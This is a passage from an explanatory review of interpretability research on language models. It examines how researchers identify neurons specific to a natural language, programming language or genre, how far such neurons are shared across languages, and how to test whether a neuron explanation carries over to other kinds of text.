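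Gurgurov and colleagues tried to make Llama-3.1-8B answer in a different language from the question's. They asked it six everyday questions, such as "Where are you from?", in each of the 21 languages. They set the neurons for the question's language to zero and, for each neuron of the target language, added its average activation on text in that language. The model answered in the target language 42 percent of the time when they used the 1 percent of neurons with the lowest entropy, and 55 percent of the time when they used 5 percent. For example, when asked in German how it was today, it replied in Japanese that it was well. The method worked better for languages that are probably common in the training data.

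These are effects of hundreds or thousands of neurons at once. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) looked at single neurons in a multilingual task and found none that controlled the output language by itself.

### Single neurons for French and German

In smaller models, a single neuron can noticeably affect how well the model predicts text in one language. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* searched the Pythia models for neurons whose average activation over a passage indicates the passage's language. In the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, setting one French neuron to zero raised the model's loss (its prediction error) on French passages by an average of 8 percent and hardly affected other languages. In a model with about 524,000 neurons, setting a single French neuron to zero raised the loss by only 0.2 percent.

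In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) tracked a neuron that responds to German text, neuron 669 in layer 3 of the same small model, through training. By the end, it separated German from English with an F1 score of about 0.97. When the researchers fixed it at its average activation on English text, the model's loss on German text rose by more than 10 percent.

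The researchers traced this to two effects. The neuron directly raises the probability of common German tokens. It also enables neurons in later layers to recognise and continue common three-token German sequences, which they do only while the German neuron is active. They picked sequences where this second effect was large, so it may not matter for most German phrases.

The model could detect German long before it relied on neuron 669. Early in training, around the tenth saved checkpoint, it formed surprisingly many German detectors. At some point, 229 neurons reached an F1 of at least 0.85, but most lost the ability within about five checkpoints, and switching off most of them made no noticeable difference. Fixing neuron 669's value raised the loss on German text by only 0.4 percent at checkpoint 20, but by over 10 percent at checkpoint 100.

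"German text" would have been an accurate explanation for many of those 229 neurons while they lasted, although the model barely used them. An accurate description of when a neuron activates can't distinguish neuron 669 from the others.

### Programming languages

Programming languages share keywords, symbols and layout conventions, so neurons specific to one language are harder to separate from the rest. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* found one clear case in Pythia-1B, neuron 3108 in layer 6. Many programming languages use the keyword "return", but this neuron activates on it only in Go code. A reader who saw only Go code might reasonably explain the neuron as "return statements and other keywords", but that explanation would be wrong for every other language.

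LAPE does poorly at finding neurons specific to one programming language. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (Yin, Gu and Shen, 2026) used it to select neurons for five programming languages in Llama-3.1-8B, then switched each set off and had the model write programs. Switching off the "Java" neurons slightly improved the model's Java, while switching off the "Python" neurons reduced its score by 8 percent in Python and 36 percent in JavaScript. Yin and colleagues attribute this to constructs the languages share, such as "for" and "while" loops. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025), which also applied LAPE to code, warns that the results depend heavily on the chosen thresholds.

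Yin and colleagues replaced LAPE with a score that also takes account of whether the neuron affects the model's predictions. For neuron *n* and language *L*, the score is

$$\mathrm{PLS}(n,L) = \mathbb{E}_{s \in D_L}\left[\,|a_n(s)| \cdot \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(s)}{\partial a_n(s)}\right|\,\right]$$

where *s* is a code sample in that language, *aₙ(s)* is the neuron's activation, and the derivative measures how much the model's loss would change if the activation changed slightly. A neuron scores highly if it is strongly active and the predictions depend on it. To count as specific, its best language must score at least 1.5 times as high as the runner-up. The researchers ranked the neurons by their best score and kept the top 1 percent.

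They tested the selected neurons on HumanEval-X, which sets the same problems in every programming language. The table shows the percentage of problems that Llama-3.1-8B solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Neurons switched off | C++ | Java | Python | Go | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6 | 49.4 | 46.3 | 34.8 | 40.9 |
| 2,290 for C++ | 6.7 | 31.7 | 48.2 | 25.0 | 31.1 |
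| 1,008 for Java | 43.3 | 27.4 | 45.1 | 35.3 | 45.7 |
| 4,656 for Python | 29.3 | 36.6 | 7.9 | 26.8 | 9.2 |
| 315 for Go | 38.4 | 49.4 | 44.5 | 4.3 | 43.9 |

Switching off 315 Go neurons, about 0.02 percent of the model, nearly destroyed its ability to write Go but left its Java score unchanged. Switching off 315 random neurons reduced its Go score from 34.8 to 32.9 percent. Since the problems were the same in each language, the Go neurons can't simply represent the kind of task that Go programmers tend to work on.

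The "Python" neurons are much less specific. Without them, the model solved 9.2 percent of the JavaScript problems, compared with 37.2 percent with the same number of random neurons removed. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a larger model that specialises in code, removing the Python neurons barely lowered the JavaScript score. But the effect on Python was also less clear in that model, because removing the Python neurons lowered the score from 76.8 to 43.9 percent, while removing random neurons lowered it to 54.9 percent.

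The random controls also gave inconsistent results. Removing 2,290 random neurons cut Llama's C++ score by 35 percent, while removing 1,008 random neurons slightly improved its Java score. Differences of a few points in the table therefore probably mean little, but the drops for C++, Python and Go are far too large to dismiss.

Neurons that pass this test may still be active in other languages. The 1.5 rule allows a "Python" neuron to score two-thirds as high on JavaScript as on Python, and the score measures importance as well as activity. Such a neuron's top-activating examples in a mixed corpus of code might include plenty of JavaScript. Yin and colleagues also found 12,087 neurons in Llama that are highly active in all five languages. Without them, the model solved no problems in any language, although it isn't clear that each neuron represents the same thing in every language.

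### Patents, mathematics and markup

There is less evidence for other kinds of text. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* trained classifiers to recognise which part of the Pile a passage came from, such as patents, court opinions or scientific papers. It describes one neuron that activates mainly on documents from the US Patent Office. Switching this neuron off raised the model's loss on patents but barely changed its loss on other text.

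The same paper also reports a search for neurons that respond to superscripts, numerators and other parts of LaTeX, the markup scientists use for formulas. These are features of individual tokens, not whole documents, so they can't show whether any neuron responds to mathematical text in general. The paper singles out a neuron for patents but not for legal text.

A neuron that responds to patents but not to emails may be responding to the subjects, stock phrases or layout of patents. Translation makes it fairly easy to change the language of a text while keeping its subject, but few texts exist in two genres, such as a patent and a novel. Rewriting a patent to remove the legal phrasing but keep the invention would help show which feature the neuron responds to.

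A single document can also mix code with ordinary language. Many of the code neurons in the Pythia models stay inactive inside comments, the notes programmers write in ordinary language. HTML and XML, which often surround large amounts of prose, were the hardest of nine formats to recognise from neuron activations. "Activates on code files" and "activates on code" are therefore different explanations, and researchers who sample a corpus by file type can easily confuse them.

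### Is it the language or the corpus?

Comparisons between natural languages have a similar problem, because Wikipedias in different languages also differ in subject, length and style. A neuron that seems specific to Vietnamese could be responding to the most common subjects on Vietnamese Wikipedia.

Because of the activation threshold, a single topic could produce a false language neuron only if the corpus were extremely lopsided. Suppose a neuron activates on 60 percent of tokens in descriptions of plant species and 1 percent of other tokens, whatever the language. If such descriptions make up half of the Vietnamese sample, the neuron's rate there is about 31 percent, below the threshold in LLaMA-2-70B. To reach 54 percent, the descriptions would have to make up nine-tenths of the sample. If they also made up a twentieth of the text in each of four other languages, the entropy would be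 0.85, perhaps low enough for LAPE to select the neuron. Script and spelling are more plausible causes, because they affect nearly every token.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* used European Parliament debates in every language to reduce differences in subject, which makes French and German hard to separate by topic alone. But the paper warns that its classifiers might still have picked up a style or topic, because all the debates resemble each other. A neuron that responds only to French parliamentary speech would pass this test as easily as one that responds to French in general, and telling them apart would require testing them on other French text.

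Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, separated language from script more directly. They ran LAPE on Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, using FLORES+, a collection of the same sentences in many languages. LAPE still found neurons for individual languages, so it can find them without differences in subject matter between the languages' texts.

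The researchers then rewrote the sentences in non-Latin scripts, such as Hindi and Chinese, in Latin letters and selected neurons again. If *A* is the set of neurons for Hindi in its own script and *B* is the set for romanised Hindi, their overlap is

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

which is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. In Llama-3.2-1B the overlap was typically below 0.3. Two sets of equal size with an overlap of 0.3 share 46 percent of their neurons, so Verma and colleagues' phrase "near-disjoint" is a little strong for the higher values. But most of the neurons changed even though every sentence had the same words in the same order.

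Verma and colleagues found that the larger models could translate a good deal of romanised Hindi, yet the overlap was still low. Poor comprehension is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect. However, a conversion program produced the romanised text, and its spellings are probably less familiar to the models than those people use online.

Romanised Hindi shared almost no neurons with English, though both use the Latin alphabet, so these neurons seem to track more than the script. *Neural FOXP2* (2026) makes a similar argument from Spanish. It steered a model towards Hindi or Spanish as its default language and succeeded with Spanish, even though Spanish and English use the same alphabet. The neurons could still be responding to letter sequences and common words typical of Spanish.

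When Verma and colleagues shuffled the words in each sentence, LAPE selected many of the same neurons as before, with overlaps often above 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts. If the shuffling split sentences at spaces, it would have changed little in Chinese, Japanese and Thai, which don't put spaces between words. But Korean and the Cyrillic-script languages do use spaces, and their results were also very stable. Most of these neurons therefore seem to respond little to grammar that depends on word order.

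An odd result from a Persian model suggests that a language neuron need not reflect any knowledge of the language. *A Computational Approach to Language Contact* (2026) applied LAPE to ParsBERT, a version of BERT for Persian. Japanese had by far the most language-specific neurons, while English, French, German and Turkish had very few or none. The paper concludes that ParsBERT has many neurons specialised for Japanese, but they seem more likely to react to characters the model had seldom seen, since a model trained for Persian probably learned little Japanese.

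### What are these neurons for?

Mondal and colleagues tested whether language-specific neurons hold a model's ability in a language. They changed the activations of these neurons in Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo to try to improve performance in languages such as Hindi, Urdu and Vietnamese. Raising the activations improved performance by less than one percentage point at best when the models judged whether one sentence follows from another. Fine-tuning only those neurons didn't help either.

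They also argue that setting the neurons to zero makes the model worse at predicting text but does little harm to its performance on tasks. Their results for Llama support this for one task but not the other. On the sentence-judging task, where the model only has to choose one of three labels, accuracy in Hindi fell from 75.0 to 74.4 percent. On a task where the model had to write an answer found in a passage, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 38 to 23 percent in Hindi and from 56 to 33 percent in Chinese. The neurons may therefore matter more for writing a language than for understanding it, which would also fit the success of language forcing.

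Mondal and colleagues also selected the neurons that most often exceed a high activation level in a language, and this second method chose a largely different set from the first. The difference is unsurprising because the second method never compares languages, so it can select neurons that are highly active in all of them. Setting these neurons to zero in Llama barely changed its written answers. Two researchers could therefore publish lists of "Hindi neurons" for the same model that share few neurons, and only one list would contain neurons that matter much for writing Hindi.

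Gurgurov and colleagues are more optimistic. They add to the neurons' activations instead of overwriting them, which preserves more of the neurons' original activity. They report that translation improved by up to 10 percent, while other tasks improved modestly or not at all.

The experiments by Verma and colleagues also suggest that these neurons mainly help produce the written form. In Llama-3.2-1B, they took the neurons that LAPE chose for English only when the text was in its original form, and replaced their activations with averages from Hindi text. This raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, to 1.5 times its normal value. Doing the same to neurons that LAPE also chose after the text was romanised changed perplexity by only about 5 percent in either language.

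Verma and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the neurons unaffected by changes in script or word order matter most for generating text. Their word-order experiment supports this. Setting the neurons unaffected by shuffling to zero nearly tripled perplexity in Hindi, while doing the same to the affected neurons changed little. The script experiment suggests the opposite, though one of its results is hard to interpret. Replacing the activations of the script-specific Hindi neurons cut perplexity to 0.31 times normal in the small model but raised it to 7.74 times normal in Llama-3-8B. The researchers attribute the apparent improvement to the small model switching into fluent English.

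LAPE also misses some neurons that help a model handle several languages. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) identified neurons that move hidden states between language-specific regions and a region that the languages share. Some of these neurons tend to be language-specific, but others serve several languages, especially closely related ones, and LAPE would miss many of those because it looks for low entropy.

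### How a topic label can hide a language

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* measured how well each neuron separated one language from the rest in a task about antonyms in several languages. Several neurons separated Arabic perfectly. Some of their descriptions mention Arabic, but one begins "tokens associated with question words" and another "tokens highlighting relationships". These two descriptions may have missed that the neurons respond only to Arabic, but the paper's table cuts the descriptions short, so the full versions might mention it. The neurons might also respond to question words or relationships in every language, with only the Arabic prompts happening to activate them in this task.

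Culture is even easier to confuse with language. Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, applied the entropy method to proverbs, survey answers, stories and other material from six cultures, then excluded the neurons that LAPE had linked to each culture's language using Wikipedia text. On average, 57 percent of the culture neurons remained. The other 43 percent were also language neurons, so a researcher with only the cultural material might have labelled a Danish-language neuron "Danish customs". Some of the remaining 57 percent may also be mislabelled, because proverbs and survey answers differ from encyclopaedia articles in style as well as culture.

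The French neurons in the Pythia models show how top-activating examples could mislead someone explaining a neuron. These neurons activate on French names and other strongly French words even in text that isn't French. In a corpus of English news, those might be the only tokens that activate such a neuron, and "French names" would look like an excellent explanation. In French text, the neuron would activate on nearly every token. If it activated on 90 percent of French tokens and names made up 2 percent of French tokens, "French names" would have a recall of about 2 percent, though its precision could still be perfect.

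A corpus of French parliamentary debates would mislead in a different way. Almost every sentence activates the neuron, so small differences in strength decide which ten rank highest. If several of those happen to concern fishing quotas, a reader may conclude that the neuron represents "fisheries policy". The activation rate would reveal the mistake, because a neuron for fisheries policy should be inactive for most of the corpus, whereas this one would also activate on the budget, the minutes and the speaker's calls for order.

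## Does a neuron that fires in several kinds of text stand for the same thing in each?

Some neurons stand for the same thing in different kinds of text. In multilingual models, the neurons that best detect a concept such as "earthquake" in one language are much more likely than chance to be among its best detectors in another, but most are not. Nobody appears to have counted how many of the rest respond to an unrelated concept in the second language. For prose and code, the evidence comes from a handful of neurons.

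### What would count as evidence?

A neuron that activates in two languages may stand for a different concept in each. Most studies call a neuron active whenever its value is above zero, so a neuron could count as active on English sentences about earthquakes and Swahili sentences about weddings. To test whether it stands for the same concept in both languages, a researcher needs sentences in each language labelled for that concept, and a score for how well the neuron detects the concept in each.

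Sajjad and colleagues call this neuron search, because it looks for the neurons that detect a given concept. One common score is average precision. The researcher ranks all the sentences by the neuron's activation and checks how near the top the sentences about the concept come. If there are *N* such sentences and the *i*-th of them has rank *rᵢ*, the score is

$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{i}{r_i}$$

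Suppose two sentences out of five are about earthquakes. If the neuron ranks them first and third, its score is (1/1 + 2/3)/2, or 0.83. If it ranks them fourth and fifth, its score is 0.33. A neuron whose ranking is unrelated to the concept scores about the same as the share of sentences that contain it, so if a tenth of the sentences are about earthquakes, chance would produce a score of about 0.1.

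These invented scores show three things that could happen to an English "earthquake" neuron:

| Neuron | "Earthquake" in English | "Joy" in English | "Earthquake" in Swahili | "Joy" in Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its meaning | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Loses its meaning | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Changes its meaning | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

If a researcher scores a neuron only against the explanation "earthquake", a low score in another kind of text could mean that the neuron has no clear meaning there or that it has a different one. Most published comparisons have this limitation, so they are better at finding neurons that keep their meaning than neurons that change it.

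As with neuron 221 in BERT, a neuron that seems to change meaning between texts may be responding to a single concept that nobody has named. *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines a concept as a unit of information recognisable as the same in different contexts, and allows for concepts that have no natural description in human terms.

### How much do languages share in BLOOM?

In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) scored neurons this way in two BLOOM models, with 560 million and 7.1 billion parameters. BLOOM is a family of multilingual models whose developers published copies saved during training. Riemenschneider and Frank also trained their own model on 16 languages, with about 257 million parameters, so that they could save copies more often.

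They took 200 concepts from WordNet, a database that lists each sense of a word separately. For each concept, they collected between 100 and 1,000 English Wikipedia sentences that contained it and 1,000 that didn't. They used a translation model, NLLB, to translate all the sentences into the other languages. For each sentence, they recorded a neuron's highest activation on any token, and used these values to compute the neuron's average precision for every concept in every language.

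They compared languages by correlating the scores of all the neurons. If the neurons that score well for "earthquake" in Spanish also score well for it in Hindi, the correlation is high. The correlations were fairly weak after 1,000 training steps and much stronger after 400,000. They were higher between some related languages with the same script, such as Hindi and Marathi, and among languages that use the Latin alphabet. But Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu, which are related but have different scripts, also resembled each other closely, so shared letters can't be the whole explanation.

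The correlation covers every neuron, including the many thousands that have little to do with the concept. Riemenschneider and Frank therefore also compared the 500 highest-scoring neurons, which they call experts. If *S₁* and *S₂* are the expert sets for one concept in two languages, the overlap is

$$O = \frac{|S_1 \cap S_2|}{500}$$

On average, about a sixth of the experts, or 83 neurons, were the same in both languages. The smaller BLOOM model has about 98,000 feed-forward neurons, so two random sets of 500 would share two or three. An overlap about 30 times higher than chance is strong evidence that languages share some of the neurons that detect concepts. But one of these 500 neurons explained from English text has only about a one in six chance of also being in the top 500 for another given language.

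An overlap of a sixth may understate how much the languages share. Two samples of English sentences would also produce somewhat different lists of the top 500 neurons, especially for a concept with only 100 examples. If two halves of the English data shared 60 percent of their experts, 17 percent would be more than a quarter of the highest overlap we could expect between languages. Riemenschneider and Frank don't report this comparison. A neuron that ranks 400th in English and 600th in Spanish also counts as unshared, although it may detect the concept almost equally well in both.

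On the other hand, some of the overlap may come from sentence length rather than the concepts, because longer sentences give a neuron more chances to reach a high activation. If sentences about elections tend to be long, neurons that respond to many common words could score well for "election" in every language. Comparing the experts for "election" in Spanish with the experts for "joy" in Hindi would show how much of the overlap arises this way, but the study doesn't report that either.

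A neuron can also rank in the top 500 with a mediocre score if the model has few good detectors of the concept, so an "expert" neuron may not detect the concept well.

### When and where does the sharing appear?

Most of the change happened between steps 1,000 and 100,000, after which the correlations barely changed. Riemenschneider and Frank think the model begins with separate representations of a concept for each language and later merges them because its capacity is limited. The timing fits this account, but it would also fit others, such as the model learning the concepts better in every language.

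Before training, the first of the model's 24 layers held more experts than any other. A layer with random weights can still react to which words a sentence contains, and that is enough to pick out many sentences about earthquakes. After training, the early layers still held many experts, but languages shared few of them. Sharing was greatest in layers 10 to 17 and fell again near the output, where the model has to choose words in a particular language. The larger BLOOM model showed the same pattern.

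A neuron in an early layer labelled "earthquake" may be responding to the English word, while one in the middle layers is more likely to respond to the idea. Anyone applying an English explanation to Spanish text should probably check the neuron's layer as well as the explanation's score. Yin and colleagues describe something similar for programming languages, where the middle layers represent concepts in a form the languages share.

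### What do the machine translations do to the result?

Translating the same sentences into every language keeps the subject matter constant, so the study avoids the mismatched corpora that make some language-specific neurons hard to interpret. But it also carries over every accidental feature of the English sentences. Suppose many of the earthquake sentences mention Japan. A neuron that responds to Japan would score well for "earthquake" in English, and also in Spanish and Hindi, because the translations mention Japan too. The study would count it as a shared earthquake neuron, even though it might do much worse on earthquake reports originally written in Spanish, which might more often be about Chile or Mexico.

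Translated text may also stay closer to English than ordinary writing in the same language does. If the translator leaves names or technical terms unchanged, or follows English sentence structure, some neurons will receive nearly the same input in both languages. This would raise the overlap, especially between languages that use the Latin alphabet.

Translation errors would usually lower the measured overlap between languages. For example, one of the 200 concepts is "bourbon" in the sense of a person, which a translator could easily mistake for the whisky. Errors are probably more common in languages with less training data, which would make those languages appear to share less than they do.

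Even a perfect translation can give different spellings to words that English spells alike. The concepts include both "march" as an activity and "March" as a month. A neuron that responds to the spelling would detect both well in English, but might detect neither in Spanish, where the words are *marcha* and *marzo*. Its lower scores would then look like the loss of two meanings, even though the neuron never represented either.

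It is hard to say which of these effects is largest. The result is best read as an estimate of how much sharing there is when only the language changes. Text originally written in Swahili also covers different topics, so an explanation would probably fit it less well than it fits translated sentences.

### Writing English with Spanish neurons

To test whether the expert neurons affect what the model writes, Riemenschneider and Frank used only Spanish sentences to find the top 500 neurons for each concept. They fixed each neuron at its median activation on the Spanish sentences about that concept, then had the smaller BLOOM model generate 100 short texts per concept from only a start-of-text marker. They used a program to identify the language of each text.

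At step 10,000, the texts were mainly in Spanish. The Spanish "earthquake" neurons, for instance, produced a passage in Spanish about tremors and volcanoes. At step 400,000, most of the texts were in English, and the same procedure produced a report of strong earthquakes in Japan. Neurons found from Chinese sentences changed similarly. Neurons found from Swahili sentences never produced much Swahili during training, probably because the model had learned so little of it.

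This is good evidence that, by the end of training, neurons found in one language can convey the same concept in another. Setting them to values typical of Spanish text didn't make the model write Spanish, so as a group they seem to represent the subject more than the language. The model may write in English by default because English is common in BLOOM's training data.

The evidence about the subject of the generated text is weaker than the evidence about its language. Riemenschneider and Frank counted languages across all 200 concepts but mostly illustrate the subjects with examples, some of which are unconvincing. For example, the Chinese "earthquake" neurons produced an English text about risks to a city and its infrastructure, with some garbled numbers. The experiment also changes 500 neurons at once. If only 83 of them are also English experts for the concept, those 83 could produce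 the whole effect while the others do nothing or represent something else in English.

### Do languages share neurons for grammar?

Grammatical labels offer a check on the BLOOM result that doesn't depend on machine translation. *Same Neurons, Different Languages* (Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues, 2022) used sentences from 43 languages in which linguists had labelled each word's grammatical features. It covered 14 categories, including number (singular or plural), gender, case and tense, in multilingual BERT and two sizes of a similar model, XLM-R.

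For each language and category, they trained a probe to predict the feature from a word's hidden state in the last layer, then picked the 50 coordinates that helped the probe most. Words in the test set never appeared in training in any form, so the probe couldn't succeed by memorising that "dogs" is plural.

On average, about 20 percent of the 50 coordinates were the same in two languages. A hidden state in multilingual BERT has only 768 coordinates, so two random sets of 50 would share about 6.5 percent, and the observed overlap is about three times that. The overlap for the concepts in BLOOM was slightly lower, at a sixth, but it was about 30 times what chance would produce. Raw overlap percentages from different studies are therefore not comparable unless the number of neurons is similar.

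Stańczak and colleagues tested whether each pair of languages shared more coordinates than chance would predict. The table gives the percentage of pairs that passed for five of the 14 categories. The bottom row covers all 14 and is calculated from the published rates.

| Category | Pairs of languages | Multilingual BERT | XLM-R base | XLM-R large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 666 | 40% | 51% | 74% |
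| Part of speech | 861 | 4% | 27% | 70% |
| Gender | 378 | 15% | 32% | 19% |
| Case | 300 | 10% | 18% | 17% |
| Mood | 105 | 0% | 7% | 5% |
| All 14 categories | 3,196 | 14% | 30% | 42% |

Two languages can fail the test and still have something in common, because the researchers made it stricter to allow for the large number of comparisons. If they corrected each category separately, a pair of languages in multilingual BERT would need to share about 12 of the 50 coordinates for grammatical number, when chance alone gives about three. A pair that shares eight would fail, even though chance alone probably doesn't explain the overlap.

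Sharing tended to be lower for categories with many possible values. It was higher between closely related languages and for languages with more training data. Stańczak and colleagues also conclude that larger models share less, perhaps because they have enough capacity to represent languages separately. In the table, larger models do share less for most categories, but not for number and part of speech, which make up nearly half of the comparisons. The larger XLM-R also has more coordinates (1,024), so less overlap arises by chance and a given overlap passes the test more easily. The effect of size is therefore unclear.

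These results are limited evidence about single neurons for two reasons. First, the probes identify coordinates that are informative about a feature, whether their values rise or fall with it. A coordinate could rise on feminine nouns in Spanish and fall on them in Russian, and the study would still count it as shared. Average precision would detect this reversal because it rewards only high activations. Second, these are hidden-state coordinates, like those in the 2021 BERT study. If the model uses one direction for plurals in every language, the same coordinates will be informative in every language, even if none of them means anything by itself.

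*Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2022) measured, without probes, how neurons affect whether a verb agrees with its subject. In models that predict the next word, it found that languages shared the neurons involved. Because the method measures effects on the model's output, it can show that the neurons do a similar job across languages, and not just that they contain similar information.

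### What has later work added?

In *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026) looked for neurons involved in stereotypes in English, Chinese, German and Filipino, using data that human translators prepared. For example, they asked a model to fill in the blank in "[...] are always too sensitive about things" and measured how strongly it preferred "Women" to "Men". They then estimated how much each neuron added to this preference as its activation rose from zero to its normal value.

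They used the same overlap measure as the BLOOM study, with the top 500 neurons for each language. The overlap ranged from 6.6 percent for Chinese and Filipino in Olmo 3 to 30.6 percent for Chinese and English in Llama 3.1. Both are far above chance, since two random sets of 500 neurons in Llama 3.1 would share less than one on average. So overlap of roughly this size doesn't depend on machine translation.

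But the study selected neurons by their effect on a word choice, and most of them were in layers close to the output, where BLOOM's languages also shared relatively few neurons. So the overlap might be higher for neurons that detect the same stereotypes earlier in the model.

Gamboa and colleagues think the low figures for Filipino show that models represent bias differently in languages with less training data. A simpler possible explanation is that their Filipino sentences covered only gender and sexuality, while the other languages also had sentences about subjects such as religion, age and disability. Comparing Chinese with Filipino therefore partly meant comparing different stereotypes.

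Their results also show why overlap needs a control. In Gemma 3, the neurons for age bias and disability bias overlapped by 43 percent, about twice the overlap between English and Chinese. This doesn't show that "old" and "disabled" mean the same thing to the model. The prompts all had the same format, and some of the shared neurons may help the model fill in blanks. Switching off the selected neurons in Llama 3.1 cut its score on general knowledge tests from 53 to 43 percent, so at least some of them do more than represent stereotypes.

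In *Sharing Matters*, Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024) checked only whether neurons were active, but did so one example at a time. They gave the same questions in ten languages to BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM trained to follow instructions. For each question, they grouped the neurons by whether each was active in all ten languages, several, one or none. Almost no neuron stayed in the same group for every question.

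This is weaker evidence that sharing is unstable than it seems, because the standard is extremely strict. One task had 348 questions about capital cities. A neuron with a 99 percent chance of staying in its usual group on each question would have only a 3 percent chance of staying there on all 348. The result does show that "shared" describes how a neuron behaves on particular text, since a neuron shared on one question may not be shared on the next.

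On a task where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, about 10 percent of neurons were active in all ten languages. Switching them off cut accuracy in German from 41.8 to 3.5 percent, while switching off a random 15 percent of neurons made no difference. Guessing among the task's three possible answers would give about 33 percent, so a score of 3.5 percent suggests that the model had stopped giving valid answers at all. These neurons may be needed to produce any answer, which is different from representing the same concept in ten languages.

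Wang and colleagues also found that related languages don't always share more neurons than unrelated ones. In the later layers, German shared about as many with Chinese as with French. This may be peculiar to BLOOM, because its developers didn't choose German as a training language. In Llama 3, *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages* (2025) found more overlap between Arabic and Hebrew than between Arabic and Swahili, which agrees better with the results for grammar.

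### What can an average overlap hide?

Individual neurons could behave in very different ways and still give an average overlap of a sixth. If 83 of the 500 English experts for "earthquake" are also experts in Swahili, the other 417 could all respond weakly to earthquakes in Swahili, or they could all be excellent detectors of "joy" in that language. The overlap would be the same. The correlation between languages is no better at revealing such cases. If the model has 98,000 neurons and the correlation is 0.8, shuffling the Swahili scores of 100 typical neurons would lower it by less than 0.001.

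We also can't tell from the average whether the model has a core of neurons that work in every language. Suppose we compare English with five other languages and find that each shares a sixth of the English experts. If the same 83 neurons are shared each time, a sixth of the English experts work in all six languages, but if each language shares an independent selection, only about one in 7,800 does. An explanation of a core neuron would be useful almost anywhere, whereas explanations of other neurons would need checking in each new language.

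*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* has a small example of a neuron whose apparent meaning changes while similar neurons keep theirs. The researchers found neurons that activated on the names of athletes in particular sports. When they calculated each neuron's average activation on every token in the vocabulary, most responded to words about the sport in general, but the hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada. Describing the whole group as sport neurons would be right for most of them but wrong for the hockey neuron.

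A neuron that detects a concept well in one language is much more likely than a random neuron to detect it well in another, and the chance is probably better in the middle layers. Even so, most of the top detectors in one language aren't among the top detectors in another. We don't know how many of them change to an unrelated concept. Riemenschneider and Frank's scores could help answer this, because they cover every combination of neuron, concept and language. One could check whether each neuron's best concept in English is also its best in Swahili, though with only 200 concepts, this would miss many changes.

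### Prose, code and formal text

No comparable estimate is available for prose and code. The documented cases are individual neurons, and researchers established them in different ways:

| Neuron | Reading in prose | Reading in code or formal text | How researchers established it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 139 in Gemma 3 270M (*DUNE*) | Conversation | Web styling code | Split the neuron into subunits and described each |
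| Neuron 543 in Gemma 3 270M (*DUNE*) | Everyday prose | Mathematical notation | Split the neuron into subunits and described each |
| A neuron in a small model (Bricken and colleagues) | Dialogue, academic citations and Korean | HTTP requests | Read passages that activate it |
| Sentence-end neurons in Pythia (*Finding Neurons in a Haystack*) | Punctuation that ends a sentence | Possibly dots in web addresses | Calculated which next tokens the neurons promote |

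The neuron that Bricken and colleagues describe is the clearest case of a neuron whose meaning changes with the text, because dialogue and HTTP requests have nothing obvious in common. The two neurons from *DUNE* are plausible cases, but "everyday prose" is so broad that it could cover several more specific triggers. None of these results comes from scoring the same concept in both kinds of text, so they show that the neurons respond to both but not how well either label would work.

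The sentence-end neurons are more ambiguous. They always activate on punctuation that ends a sentence. They make most capitalised words more likely to come next, especially words like "Finally" and "However", and most lowercase words less likely. But the lowercase words they promote most include "amazon" and "wordpress", which suggests that they also help the model write web addresses. If so, a researcher with a corpus of novels might explain one of these neurons as "end of sentence", while a researcher with a corpus of web links might explain the same neuron as "start of a site name". "A full stop" might cover both, in which case the neuron would have a single trigger and only the typical next word would change. The evidence comes from the neurons' output weights, so it shows what they promote better than what activates them.

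Researchers have also found signs that models connect code with ordinary words. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* had CodeLlama translate a loop from Java to Rust, and read off the tokens its intermediate layers seemed to favour. Where Rust uses two dots to mark a range of numbers, those layers favoured words such as "range", "until" and "through". If the model represents this code and its English description similarly, it might well use some of the same neurons for both. But several of these words are also keywords in other programming languages. The method also reads whole hidden states, so it can't show whether any single neuron keeps its meaning.

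The same study found that switching off English-specific neurons did little harm to the model's predictions on code. This shows that some neurons matter much more for prose than for code, but the researchers chose them for that reason, so the result provides little evidence about neurons that are active in both.

A fairer test would need passages that express the same concept in prose and in code. The study's data might offer a start, since it includes 581 short pieces of code, each written in seven programming languages, and most of the programs they come from have matching comments. Researchers could compare the neurons that detect sorting in code with those that detect it in comments. But comments often repeat names from the code below them, so researchers would have to make sure that the neurons weren't just responding to the same words.

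## How should an explanation be tested before it is used on other text?

Before using an explanation on legal contracts, a researcher should test it on legal contracts. A larger sample of the text the explanation came from can't replace this test, because that text may contain nothing that would prove the explanation wrong. The researcher also needs a measure that falls when an explanation is wrong, and many common measures barely change.

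### Which measures notice a bad explanation?

Oikarinen and colleagues describe almost every published test as a comparison of two lists. The first gives the neuron's activation on each input, and the second records whether each input fits the explanation. A measure such as F1 or correlation scores how well the lists match. To check a measure, they take a correct explanation, introduce errors into the second list and see whether the score falls.

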